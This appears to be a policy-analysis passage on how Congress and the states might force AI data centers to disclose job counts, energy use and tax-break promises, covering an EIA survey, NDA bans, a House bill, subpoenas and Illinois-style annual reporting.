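The federal energy survey that Warren and Josh Hawley requested won't count jobs. In April the Energy Information Administration told them that it planned to develop a mandatory survey of data centers, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office. The headline is slightly premature, because the agency had not yet imposed a requirement. It first had to finish voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington and the Northern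 Virginia area by the end of September, and then take public comments on the new survey.

The survey could still help outside researchers calculate jobs per megawatt at sites such as Google's in The Dalles and Meta's in Nebraska. Staff figures are already available, but researchers also need to know how much power each site uses. The survey would give them that only if the agency published energy use by site, rather than just regional totals.

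Bans on NDAs would mainly help residents before a vote. The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026) cites a ban in Pennsylvania and a bipartisan bill in the House, and the AI Now Institute wants Congress to prohibit these agreements for large development projects. A ban would let officials disclose a developer's name, its job promises and the tax breaks it wants. But if officials don't have a staff count, a ban wouldn't require the company to produce one.

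Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced the Data Center Oversight Act (H.R. 10950). It hasn't passed and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Vindman would have to reintroduce it. A new version would settle the jobs question only if it required each site to report permanent workers and contractors separately.

Subpoenas could produce the numbers sooner. The three senators had no power to compel answers, but Democrats will control the committees of both houses from January 2027. Raskin is in line to lead the House Judiciary Committee, and House chairs can usually issue subpoenas without the other party's consent. Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, could become its chair. Either could then demand payroll records, contractor lists and the job estimates a company prepared before applying for a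 tax break.

Those internal estimates would also be the best evidence of whether anyone misled the public. If a company told a county to expect 500 permanent jobs while its own plans showed 150, the senators would have evidence of a false statement. The charge would be much weaker if the two numbers matched. A company could fight the subpoena in court, though, and a committee might agree to keep some of the records confidential.

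A subpoena produces a one-time count, but a state could require job reports every year from every exempt site, as Illinois does. Unlike Illinois, it could also publish the results by name and ask for the number of contractors and megawatts. Virginia, Ohio and Texas are reconsidering their exemptions, so their legislatures could add such a rule now. It would be easiest to apply to new projects. Amazon's contract protects its Ohio exemption until at least 2055, so the company might argue that the state can't add conditions now.
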